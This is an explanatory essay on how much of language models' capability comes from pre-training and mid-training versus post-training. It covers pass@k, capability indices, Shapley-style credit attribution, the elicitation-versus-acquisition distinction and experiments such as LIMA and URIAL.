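# Whether pre-training and mid-training account for most of the capability gains once credited to post-training

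## What happens in each stage of training, and which gains was post-training credited with?

Given a passage, a large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Developers train the model in stages. In pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, selected mix of data, rich in mathematics, code, science and step-by-step reasoning. Post-training covers all later training and turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and carries out long tasks.

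Between 2022 and 2025, the most visible advances in these models came with new kinds of post-training, and post-training got much of the credit. Some people who build and study the models think instead that pre-training and mid-training supply most of the ability, and that post-training mostly brings it out.

### Pre-training

The pre-training material is web pages, books, articles and code. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists 15.6 trillion tokens for the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models and 14.3 trillion for the main run of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Nobody has to label this text, because the next token in each passage serves as the correct answer. The model reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to the token that actually follows. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output)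 to raise that probability.

The quantity that falls as training goes on is the pre-training loss, or log-perplexity. For N predicted tokens it is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

that is, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each true next token. To explain it, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", "like" 20% after "I really", and "chocolate" 1% after "I really like". The negative logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 4.61, and their average is 3.07. A model that gave "chocolate" 4% would score 2.61, and lower is better. Perplexity proper is e raised to this number, here about 21.5, which means that the first model was as unsure as someone choosing evenly among 21 or 22 tokens.

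Developers compute the figure before post-training, on held-out text that the model did not see in training. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the figure does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. He calls it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. It is a poor tool for comparing companies, though, because different training data and different tokenisers (the programs that cut text into tokens) give different values, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. It also measures prediction, and a model can predict code very well and still fail to finish a programming task.

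### Mid-training

Mid-training keeps the same objective and loss as pre-training but changes the data and the learning rate. Tu and colleagues describe a mix of question-and-answer pairs, mathematics, code, long documents, worked chains of reasoning and some instructions with their answers, along with good general text to keep the model from losing what it already has. In one such phase for Llama 3, Meta gave new material a weight of 30% and the ordinary pre-training mix 70%. Developers often lower the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, quickly at this point. They call this step annealing and save their best data for it.

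Mid-training uses much less data than pre-training, but there is no standard amount. *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power*, from IBM Research, reports experiments that used 27 billion tokens for mid-training, under 0.2% of the 15 trillion or more that pre-training can take. In the schedules that Tu and colleagues collected, the small model MiniCPM trains on a trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and then on 20 billion as the rate decays, while Apple's AFM trains on 6.3 trillion tokens in its first phase and a trillion in its second.

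Developers were doing mid-training before it had a name. IBM Research traces the practice to 2024, when some developers added a "cool-down" at the end of pre-training so that a model could handle longer inputs, and others added an annealing step to bring in high-quality material on particular subjects. The word "mid-training" then appeared in technical reports with different meanings. Microsoft used it in its phi-3.5 report for a phase that added more languages and longer documents. In the Yi-Lightning report it meant a period of controlled change in the data mix, and in the report on OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, it referred to annealing and the order of the data. Usage still varies. IBM Research counts training on long inputs as part of mid-training, whereas Wolfe (2026), in *Notes on Midtraining*, lists it as a separate stage.

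Continued pre-training is implemented in nearly the same way as mid-training. Wolfe distinguishes them by who does the training and why, though he calls the boundary blurry. Mid-training is a planned stage in building the original model, whereas in continued pre-training someone takes a finished pre-trained model, often another organisation's, and trains it further for one domain. He gives the example of Composer 2, for which the company Cursor trained the existing model Kimi-K2.5 on code before any reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues add that mid-training inherits the learning-rate schedule and part of the data mix from the previous run, which guards against forgetting, while continued pre-training may not inherit either.

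Researchers call a model that hasn't been post-trained a "base model", whether or not its developer has mid-trained it. A researcher who applies reinforcement learning to an off-the-shelf base model may therefore be starting with one that has already been trained on billions of tokens of worked solutions.

### Post-training

Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term "post-training" to OpenAI and says its first prominent public use came with the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He divides post-training into three methods.

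In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The developer collects prompts, has people or a stronger model write good responses, and trains the model on them with the same next-token loss as in pre-training, usually computed only on the response tokens. When a stronger model writes the responses, SFT is also a form of distillation.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of example responses. The model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a person or another model chooses the better one. In the classic version, the developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score r. The scores are fitted so that the probability of a judge preferring response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with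 a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. This method can train a model to give answers that no one wrote as examples, but it can only be as good as the judges and the reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question with a known result or a programming task with tests. The check marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt is 0.75 above average and each failed one is 0.25 below. GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, rescales these differences and uses them to raise or lower the probability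 of the tokens in each attempt. If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model gets no signal from that problem, so RLVR in this plain form needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

Token counts are a less natural measure of this stage than of the earlier ones, because the model writes the text it trains on, and writing it takes much of the computing power. Lambert shows figures from Microsoft AI for a million attempts on a single day of a production run. The median attempt took 7 minutes in mathematics and science, and 93 minutes and 249 turns in software engineering. He also reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. Pre-training's share falls from 67% at the start of 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while the share for post-training with reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%.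 The last quarters are projections. Even if they are right, a stage can use most of the computing power without producing most of the ability.

### How post-training came to get the credit

OpenAI made the first large claim for post-training in 2022. Its GPT-3 model had 175 billion parameters (another word for weights) and tended to continue a prompt when users wanted it to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues produced InstructGPT by putting GPT-3 models of three sizes through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. Human labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Between models of equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's outputs 85% of the time, plus or minus 3 points.

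This was a fair test of post-training, since both models came out of the same kind of pre-training. It measured whether people liked the answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, not whether a model could solve harder problems than before. When GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, the rate at which people preferred InstructGPT's answers fell from 85% to 71%, so a better prompt recovered part of the gap without further training.

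Post-training was next credited with gains in problem-solving. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI also published two curves of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, and it also rose as the model used more computing power to think about each question. This was a second way to improve a model's ability, besides a bigger pre-training run. OpenAI did not disclose how the underlying base model had changed.

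In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and published the recipe for training it. It also released a companion model, R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to the base model without supervised fine-tuning first. By Lambert's account, DeepSeek used R1-Zero to seed the reasoning behaviour of R1, which then went through fine-tuning on reasoning examples, reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning on selected outputs and a last round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero looked like strong evidence that reinforcement learning creates reasoning, because no one had shown the model example solutions in post-training. But it may have seen such solutions earlier, among the 14 trillion tokens it was trained on. According to Lambert, large-scale reinforcement learning then became the centrepiece of post-training.

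By 2026, some observers were making very strong claims for post-training. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, looked at the loss record OpenAI had just released and concluded that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was "almost entirely in post-training and in the shift to reasoning models". His one exception was the larger GPT-4.5.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for nearly the reverse. Pachocki grants that modern AI uses a variety of methods, but says that they are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. (Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program that can guess the next token needs fewer bits to record it.) Raschka makes the more modest claim that pre-training gives the model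 knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. The disputed claim extends Pachocki's to mid-training. It holds that the stages that work by next-token prediction account for most of the capability gains once credited to post-training. Even the people who run the training don't all agree with it. Kaplan, answering Pachocki twelve days later, mentions in passing that the reinforcement-learning stage "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code. If he means "teaches" literally, post-training does much more than harness an intelligence the model already has.

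### Pass@k

Log-perplexity tracks progress only until the end of next-token training, so testing the claim also requires measures that work both before and after post-training. One such measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k measures how many problems a model can solve at all, even if rarely.

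Pass@1 and pass@128 can differ greatly. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts. The chance that 128 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^128, or about 7.5%, so the model's pass@128 on that problem is about 92%. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate of a single attempt from 2% to 92%, pass@1 rises by 90 percentage points, but pass@128 can rise by only about 7.5.

In practice nobody knows the true 2%, and researchers have to estimate it from a finite number of samples. The standard formula comes from the paper on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, by Chen and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the c that are correct. Then

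pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the proportion of all possible selections of k samples that contain no correct answer. One batch of samples serves for every k up to n.

Chen and colleagues showed that putting the measured success rate c/n into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k underestimates pass@k on average. Their formula is right on average, though a single estimate can be far off. With 200 samples and a true success rate of 2%, the expected number of correct answers is four, for which the formula gives 98% at k = 128. It gives 64% for one correct answer and 0% for none. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true value of 92%. Researchers therefore report the mean over a whole benchmark, and a pass@k curve is less reliable when k is close to n or there are few problems.

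### The capability index

Pass@k describes performance on one set of problems. To follow progress over years, when models outgrow one benchmark after another, researchers combine many benchmarks into a capability index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which draws on 41 benchmarks. The method is that of Ho and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, fitted together so that

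expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

comes as close as possible to the scores on record. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. The slope sets how fast the score moves around that point. In Epoch AI's own example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty of 145.4, but a model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should climb from 39% to 59% on the one with the shallow slope and from 25% to 72% on the steep one.

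The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. The original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed fifteen months later, so the best models without long reasoning gained about 4 points over that period. GPT-5, which does use long reasoning, came out about fourteen months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scores 20 points higher. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that it fits the same kind of statistical model to about 300 AI models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with few points of overlap between internal and public results, so its scores shouldn't be compared directly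 with Epoch's.

The jump in capabilities after mid-2024 is a large part of why post-training got the credit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several metrics, which seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models. It also notes that the metrics lean towards programming and mathematics, where checkable answers make reinforcement learning easiest to apply. The timing suggests that post-training contributed, but the index can't confirm this because it is calculated only from models' benchmark scores, and nearly all of those models are finished products. A model that gained 10 points from a better pre-training run looks the same on the index as one that gained 10 from reinforcement learning.

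## What does it mean to say that a stage accounts for a gain?

An index that scores only finished models can't show which stage a gain came from. Testing a model after every stage would help, but we would still have to decide what "came from" means. Saying that pre-training and mid-training account for a gain could mean that it would not have happened without them, that they were enough to produce it, that they limit how large it can get, or that they supplied more of it than post-training did. An argument for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for an argument for another.

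### Necessary, sufficient, a ceiling or the larger share

A stage is necessary for a gain if the gain disappears when a researcher leaves that stage out and keeps the rest of the training the same. By this test, pre-training is necessary for almost every gain. A network with random weights writes random tokens, so an automatic check practically never marks an attempt right, and reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce. But post-training may be just as necessary to the same gain, so we learn little from this test about which stage accounts for it. A gain may also need only a small contribution from a necessary stage. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models on synthetic reasoning problems and controlled what each stage contained. Reinforcement learning extended a model's reasoning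 to a new kind of setting only if pre-training had included some exposure to that setting, but a minimal amount was enough.

Saying that the earlier stages account for a gain usually means that the ability is complete by the end of mid-training and that a simple step, such as a better prompt or a choice among several sampled answers, will bring it out. Hardly anyone means that the earlier stages are sufficient on their own, since a base model tends to continue a question when the user wants an answer. Researchers therefore test the claim by trying simple steps on the base model and measuring how much of its gap with the post-trained model they close. For example, adding worked examples to GPT-3's prompt closed only part of its gap with InstructGPT. The conclusion depends heavily on which steps count as simple.

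If the earlier stages set a ceiling, post-training can make a model more reliable but can't make it solve problems that the base model could never solve. The natural test is pass@k at a large k. If a model solves even one problem after reinforcement learning that was out of reach before, the claim is false for that model. Finding no such problem supports the claim only up to the number of samples drawn. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but not out of reach.

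Even when the base model limits which problems a model can solve after post-training, post-training may produce most of the visible gain. For example, it may raise the success rate of a single attempt from 2% to 92% while hardly changing pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds.

To say that a stage contributed the larger share of a gain, one needs a score for every combination of stages and a rule for dividing the gain among the stages, and the choice of rule can change which stage gets the larger share.

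### Dividing a gain between two stages

Suppose a base model scores 10% on a test. It scores 20% with mid-training alone, 15% with reinforcement learning alone, and 50% with both. The total gain is 40 points.

One way to assign credit is to follow the order in which the developer ran the stages. Mid-training raises the score from 10 to 20 and gets 10 points of credit, and reinforcement learning raises it from 20 to 50 and gets 30. In the reverse order, reinforcement learning gets only 5 points, for raising the score from 10 to 15, and mid-training gets 35, for raising it from 15 to 50. Another way is to start from the finished model and remove one stage at a time, as researchers do in an ablation study. The score then falls by 35 points without mid-training and by 30 without reinforcement learning. These losses add up to 65 points, although the total gain was only 40.

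| Way of giving credit | Mid-training | Reinforcement learning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline order | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Reverse order | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Removing one stage at a time | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Shapley average | 22.5 | 17.5 | 40 |

The rules disagree because the two stages interact. The size of the interaction is

50 − 20 − 15 + 10 = 25

Suppose mid-training alone adds 10 points to a model's score, reinforcement learning alone adds 5, and the two together add 40. The extra 25 points depend on both stages. If we credit each stage with the gain measured when it is added, the 25 points go to whichever stage comes second, which is normally reinforcement learning. If we instead credit each stage with the points lost when it is removed, we count the 25 points twice. Strong interactions like this occur in real models. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement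 learning left most of the base models near zero on the AIME, but added 8 to 12 points to a six-benchmark average when it followed mid-training.

The last row of the table uses a method that Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. It averages each participant's contribution over all possible orders of joining. Mid-training gets (10 + 35)/2 = 22.5 and reinforcement learning gets (30 + 5)/2 = 17.5. With two participants, this splits the interaction equally, which is how *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) divides it between pairs of inputs to a model. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), which applies the method to forecasts of loan losses, prefers it because the result doesn't depend on an arbitrary order. It is also the only rule under which the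 credits add up to the total, participants who always add the same amount get the same credit, a participant who never adds anything gets none, and the credits for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate credits.

Mid-training comes before reinforcement learning, but that order doesn't settle how to divide the gain between them, because the relevant number depends on the decision a developer faces. For a developer who already has a mid-trained model and wants to know what reinforcement learning will add, it is the gain of 30. For one who has a working reinforcement-learning programme and is thinking of skipping mid-training, it is the loss of 35. Mid-training's share of this one gain is 25% in pipeline order, 56% by the Shapley average and 88% in reverse order, and no further measurement could determine which percentage is correct.

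A stage's share also depends on the scale used to measure gains. Capability indices use a logistic curve, on which a step from 10% to 20% is a larger gain than one from 40% to 50%. If we convert the four scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), mid-training's share in pipeline order rises from 25% to 37%.

The split of credit also depends on the starting point. Pre-training gets no credit in the example because the example begins with a pre-trained model. Suppose we begin with an untrained network and assume that, until it is pre-trained, it scores zero whatever mid-training or reinforcement learning it gets. The Shapley average over the six possible orders then gives pre-training 25.8 of the final 50 points, mid-training 13.3 and reinforcement learning 10.8. Pre-training and mid-training, the two next-token stages, together get 78% of the credit, although the finished model is the same.

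Because stages interact, the score right after a stage is also a poor guide to what that stage eventually contributes. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* gives a mathematical account in which diverse pre-training data builds abilities that stay hidden until post-training activates them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses puzzles to compare a conventionally mid-trained model with several that mixed the two kinds of training. Before reinforcement learning, the conventional model was the most accurate on puzzles like those in its training, but the best of the mixed models overtook it afterwards.

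### Elicitation and acquisition

Elicitation means making a model reliably use an ability it already has. Acquisition means giving it an ability it lacked in any usable form. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) bases the distinction on a model's "accessible support", the set of behaviours it can practically produce on a finite budget. Training that makes behaviours within this set more likely is elicitation, and training that enlarges the set is creation, the paper's word for acquisition. The training method doesn't determine which of the two occurs. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may give a model a new ability, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviours more likely.

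The definition has to include the budget, because a language model gives practically every possible text a probability above zero. In that sense every correct proof is already "present" in every model. A model that finds the right answer once in a million samples would need about 693,000 samples for an even chance of finding it. In the training run that Lambert describes, the median time per attempt for mathematics and science was seven minutes. At that rate, a single machine making one attempt at a time would take about nine years. Someone would also have to recognise the right answer among hundreds of thousands of wrong ones.

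A model can fail at a problem almost every time without lacking any of the skills the problem requires. If a solution takes twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it gets the whole solution right about once in a million attempts. If its success rate per step rises to 90%, it gets the whole solution right 12% of the time. We can accurately say either that the model has acquired the ability to solve the problem or that it has become more reliable at steps it could already do.

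Li and Liu use a standard formula that shows how reinforcement learning treats rare answers in the ideal case. If a penalty of weight β keeps the model close to its starting point, the best attainable result gives each answer y the probability

q(y) = p(y) · e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where p(y) is the base model's probability, R(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). To reach even odds, an answer that starts at 2% needs a factor of 49, and an answer that starts at one in a million needs a factor of about a million. Only a true zero would stay where it is. In practice the obstacle is finding the answer at all. With eight attempts per visit, the model would have to return to the problem 125,000 times, on average, before it had one success to reward.

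An experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell a success rate of zero from a very low one. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. All three did each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero but raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to an average success rate of 48%. Qu went back to the logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, so the test had missed a rare ability.

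Having the component skills was therefore not enough in these models. When Qu gave Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two models that failed, 100 examples of combined operations, its success rate rose to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%. These are toy problems and very small models, but the results support Qu's view that it makes no sense to ask whether reinforcement learning creates abilities without specifying the state of the base model.

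Other researchers distinguish elicitation from teaching by how much training it takes to produce an ability. *Bits That Count* estimates how much generalisable information a model absorbs during training, and reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less than teaching to reach comparable performance. Sometimes one example is enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning can close. A change that small seems unlikely to hold a new skill. These measures give a quantity instead of a yes-or-no answer, but someone still has to choose where elicitation ends. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* accepts that post-training can teach new skills, and says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

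### The level of ability and the improvement between generations

One stage can account for most of a model's ability while another accounts for most of its improvement over the previous model. If a company keeps its base model and only improves its reinforcement learning, post-training explains the whole difference between the two releases, even though the new model would be useless without pre-training.

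Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, describes a likely real case. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The comparison is little evidence of how much of o3's total ability rests on pre-training. So Mowshowitz and Pachocki may disagree less than they seem to, since Mowshowitz was describing OpenAI's progress over years and Pachocki was describing where a model's intelligence comes from.

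The improvement credited to a stage also depends on the order in which a company adds the stages. In the invented example, a company that already used reinforcement learning and then added mid-training would see its score rise from 15 to 50, and would credit mid-training. A rival that started with mid-training and then added reinforcement learning would end up with the same model, but would see its score rise from 20 to 50 and credit reinforcement learning.

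Dates alone are weaker evidence of which stage produced a gain, because a company may change several stages in the same year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in its index at April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1.

### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have five main ways of investigating these claims.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
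|---|---|---|
| Sampling a model many times before and after post-training | Which problems were already within reach, and at what cost | That an answer nobody sampled was impossible, or which earlier stage supplied the ability |
| Measuring weights and internal activity | Where a stage changed the model, and by how much | What the change was worth, since a small change in weights can have a large effect on answers |
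| Comparing pipelines with and without a stage | Whether the stage was necessary, and how strongly it interacts with others | What an off-the-shelf base model had already learned from undisclosed data |
| Training models from scratch with controlled data | What caused a gain in that setting | Whether the same holds for much larger models and ordinary text |
| Following pre-training loss over several generations | Whether next-token prediction improved | What post-training added, or how much ability a given fall in loss brings |

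Controlled training experiments give the clearest evidence of what caused a gain. Zhang and colleagues argue that causes are hard to identify in the usual pipelines because outsiders can't see the pre-training data and the stages affect one another in complicated ways. But such control is practical only with small models and artificial problems.

Loss records have the opposite strengths, as they come from the leading models themselves. OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), uses a fixed set of held-out data from the company's own codebase. But the record can't show how those models would have performed with one stage left out. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), a developer could also game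 the measure if regulators set limits on it. If a developer measures the loss after mid-training, a fall may come from either pre-training or mid-training.

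## Did instruction tuning teach models anything new?

The argument over what post-training adds began with instruction tuning, a kind of supervised fine-tuning. Together with preference training, it had turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities argued that instruction tuning adds hardly any ability and mostly changes the form of a model's answers.

### A thousand examples

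*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, alignment, the paper's term for the later training, only shows the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pre-training text contains questions followed by more questions, jokes or careful answers. Tuning would make the careful answer the usual continuation, and a small set of examples should be enough.

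To test this, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Three-quarters came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on these examples, without any preference training, and called the result LIMA. Crowd workers compared its answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model that had gone through preference training.

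Those rivals had different base models, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of tuning. Alpaca 65B is a better comparison because Zhou and colleagues made it by tuning the same LLaMA model as LIMA on 52,000 examples. People tended to prefer LIMA. In a separate test, they tuned a smaller LLaMA on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers. Using up to 16 times as many examples from one source didn't improve the grade, but filtering the examples for quality raised it by half a point on a six-point scale.

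LIMA's training set contained no conversations, yet the researchers rated 45% of its replies in ten live conversations as excellent. When they added 30 sample dialogues and retrained it, the share rose to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Ten conversations are a small sample, but 30 dialogues are very unlikely to have taught the model to converse from scratch.

### Prompting instead of tuning

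Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how tuning changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the matching base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the tuned model's token. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. Many of the exceptions were stylistic or cautionary words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

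These percentages may understate the change. The base model always received the tuned model's preceding text, so it never had to start an answer or recover from its own mistake. Also, 8% of a 200-token solution to a math problem is 16 tokens, and one wrong token can make the final answer wrong.

Lin and colleagues' second experiment is better evidence, because the base model had to write the whole answer. They put a general instruction and three sample answers, 1,011 tokens in total, before every question and did not change the model's weights. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5. With this prompt, called URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher than their official tuned versions.

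| Base model | With URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The largest base model scored 3.33 with only a plain template around the question, so the prompt closed the whole gap. But Lin and colleagues acknowledged that programming, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

The result didn't carry over well to other models. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, base models with the URIAL prompt came close to their tuned versions, but only Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both from the original experiment, matched them. The prompted models did much worse on the second turn, perhaps because the prompt contained no example of a longer conversation. A prompt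 could therefore bring out most of the behaviour people wanted in a single answer, but tuning maintained it better over a conversation.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In 2023 many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, a form of distillation, and some reported that their models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitations from base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

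Fine-tuning models to imitate ChatGPT across a broad range of topics did not improve on the base model in any of the factual knowledge or programming benchmarks, and more imitation data sometimes lowered scores. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model. The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and crowd workers often missed their errors.

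This supports Zhou and colleagues' conclusion but weakens their evidence. If people mistake a good style for ability, a preference study can show that a thousand examples were enough to make LIMA's answers appealing, but not that LIMA had anything like GPT-4's ability.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. Training LLaMA models on these examples brought their accuracy on the benchmark close to ChatGPT's. The examples could supply only a small part of the facts in the benchmark, so most of the gain probably came from better recall of facts the models had already learned.

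### More examples, better reasoning

The main experimental objection came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples for a particular task and scored the answers as right or wrong. In mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps, performance P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

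P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.8. The curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't pass 100%, but it hadn't flattened after a few hundred examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues then trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24%. Preference scores therefore seem to be a very poor measure of mathematical ability.

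They also sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. This rules out the claim that a few examples saturate every skill. It doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught new reasoning, since carrying out known steps more reliably would also reduce these errors. The base model still mattered, because the models that started ahead on a task stayed ahead at every amount of data.

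Fine-tuning can also add facts. The same researchers wrote questions about 100 events that took place after Llama-3-8B's pre-training data ended, such as who fathered the singer of Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. Fine-tuning the base model on the events raised its accuracy on these two-step questions from 12% to 37%. A copy first trained on two-step reasoning with older material improved from 27% to 55%. The facts can't have come from pre-training, but it is harder to tell how much of the reasoning did. By this point the two sides were also using "capabilities" in different senses.

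### Putting a number on "superficial"

Zhou and colleagues had not defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", so almost any result could fit their hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), replaces these words with a quantity. Let θ be a model's weights, T a task and δ a target score. The complexity of the task, given the model, is

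C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches δ on T with the help of θ

A model that already holds nearly everything a task requires needs only a short program to perform it. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights, which puts evidence from prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale, in bits. No procedure can compute the length of the shortest working program in general, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

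The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 reached 72.2% on GSM8K with 4,358 bits of extra information, which is about 545 bytes, or less than a page of text. Without help, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. All three came from the end of the first training stage, before mid-training. By this measure, they needed very little extra information for school mathematics.

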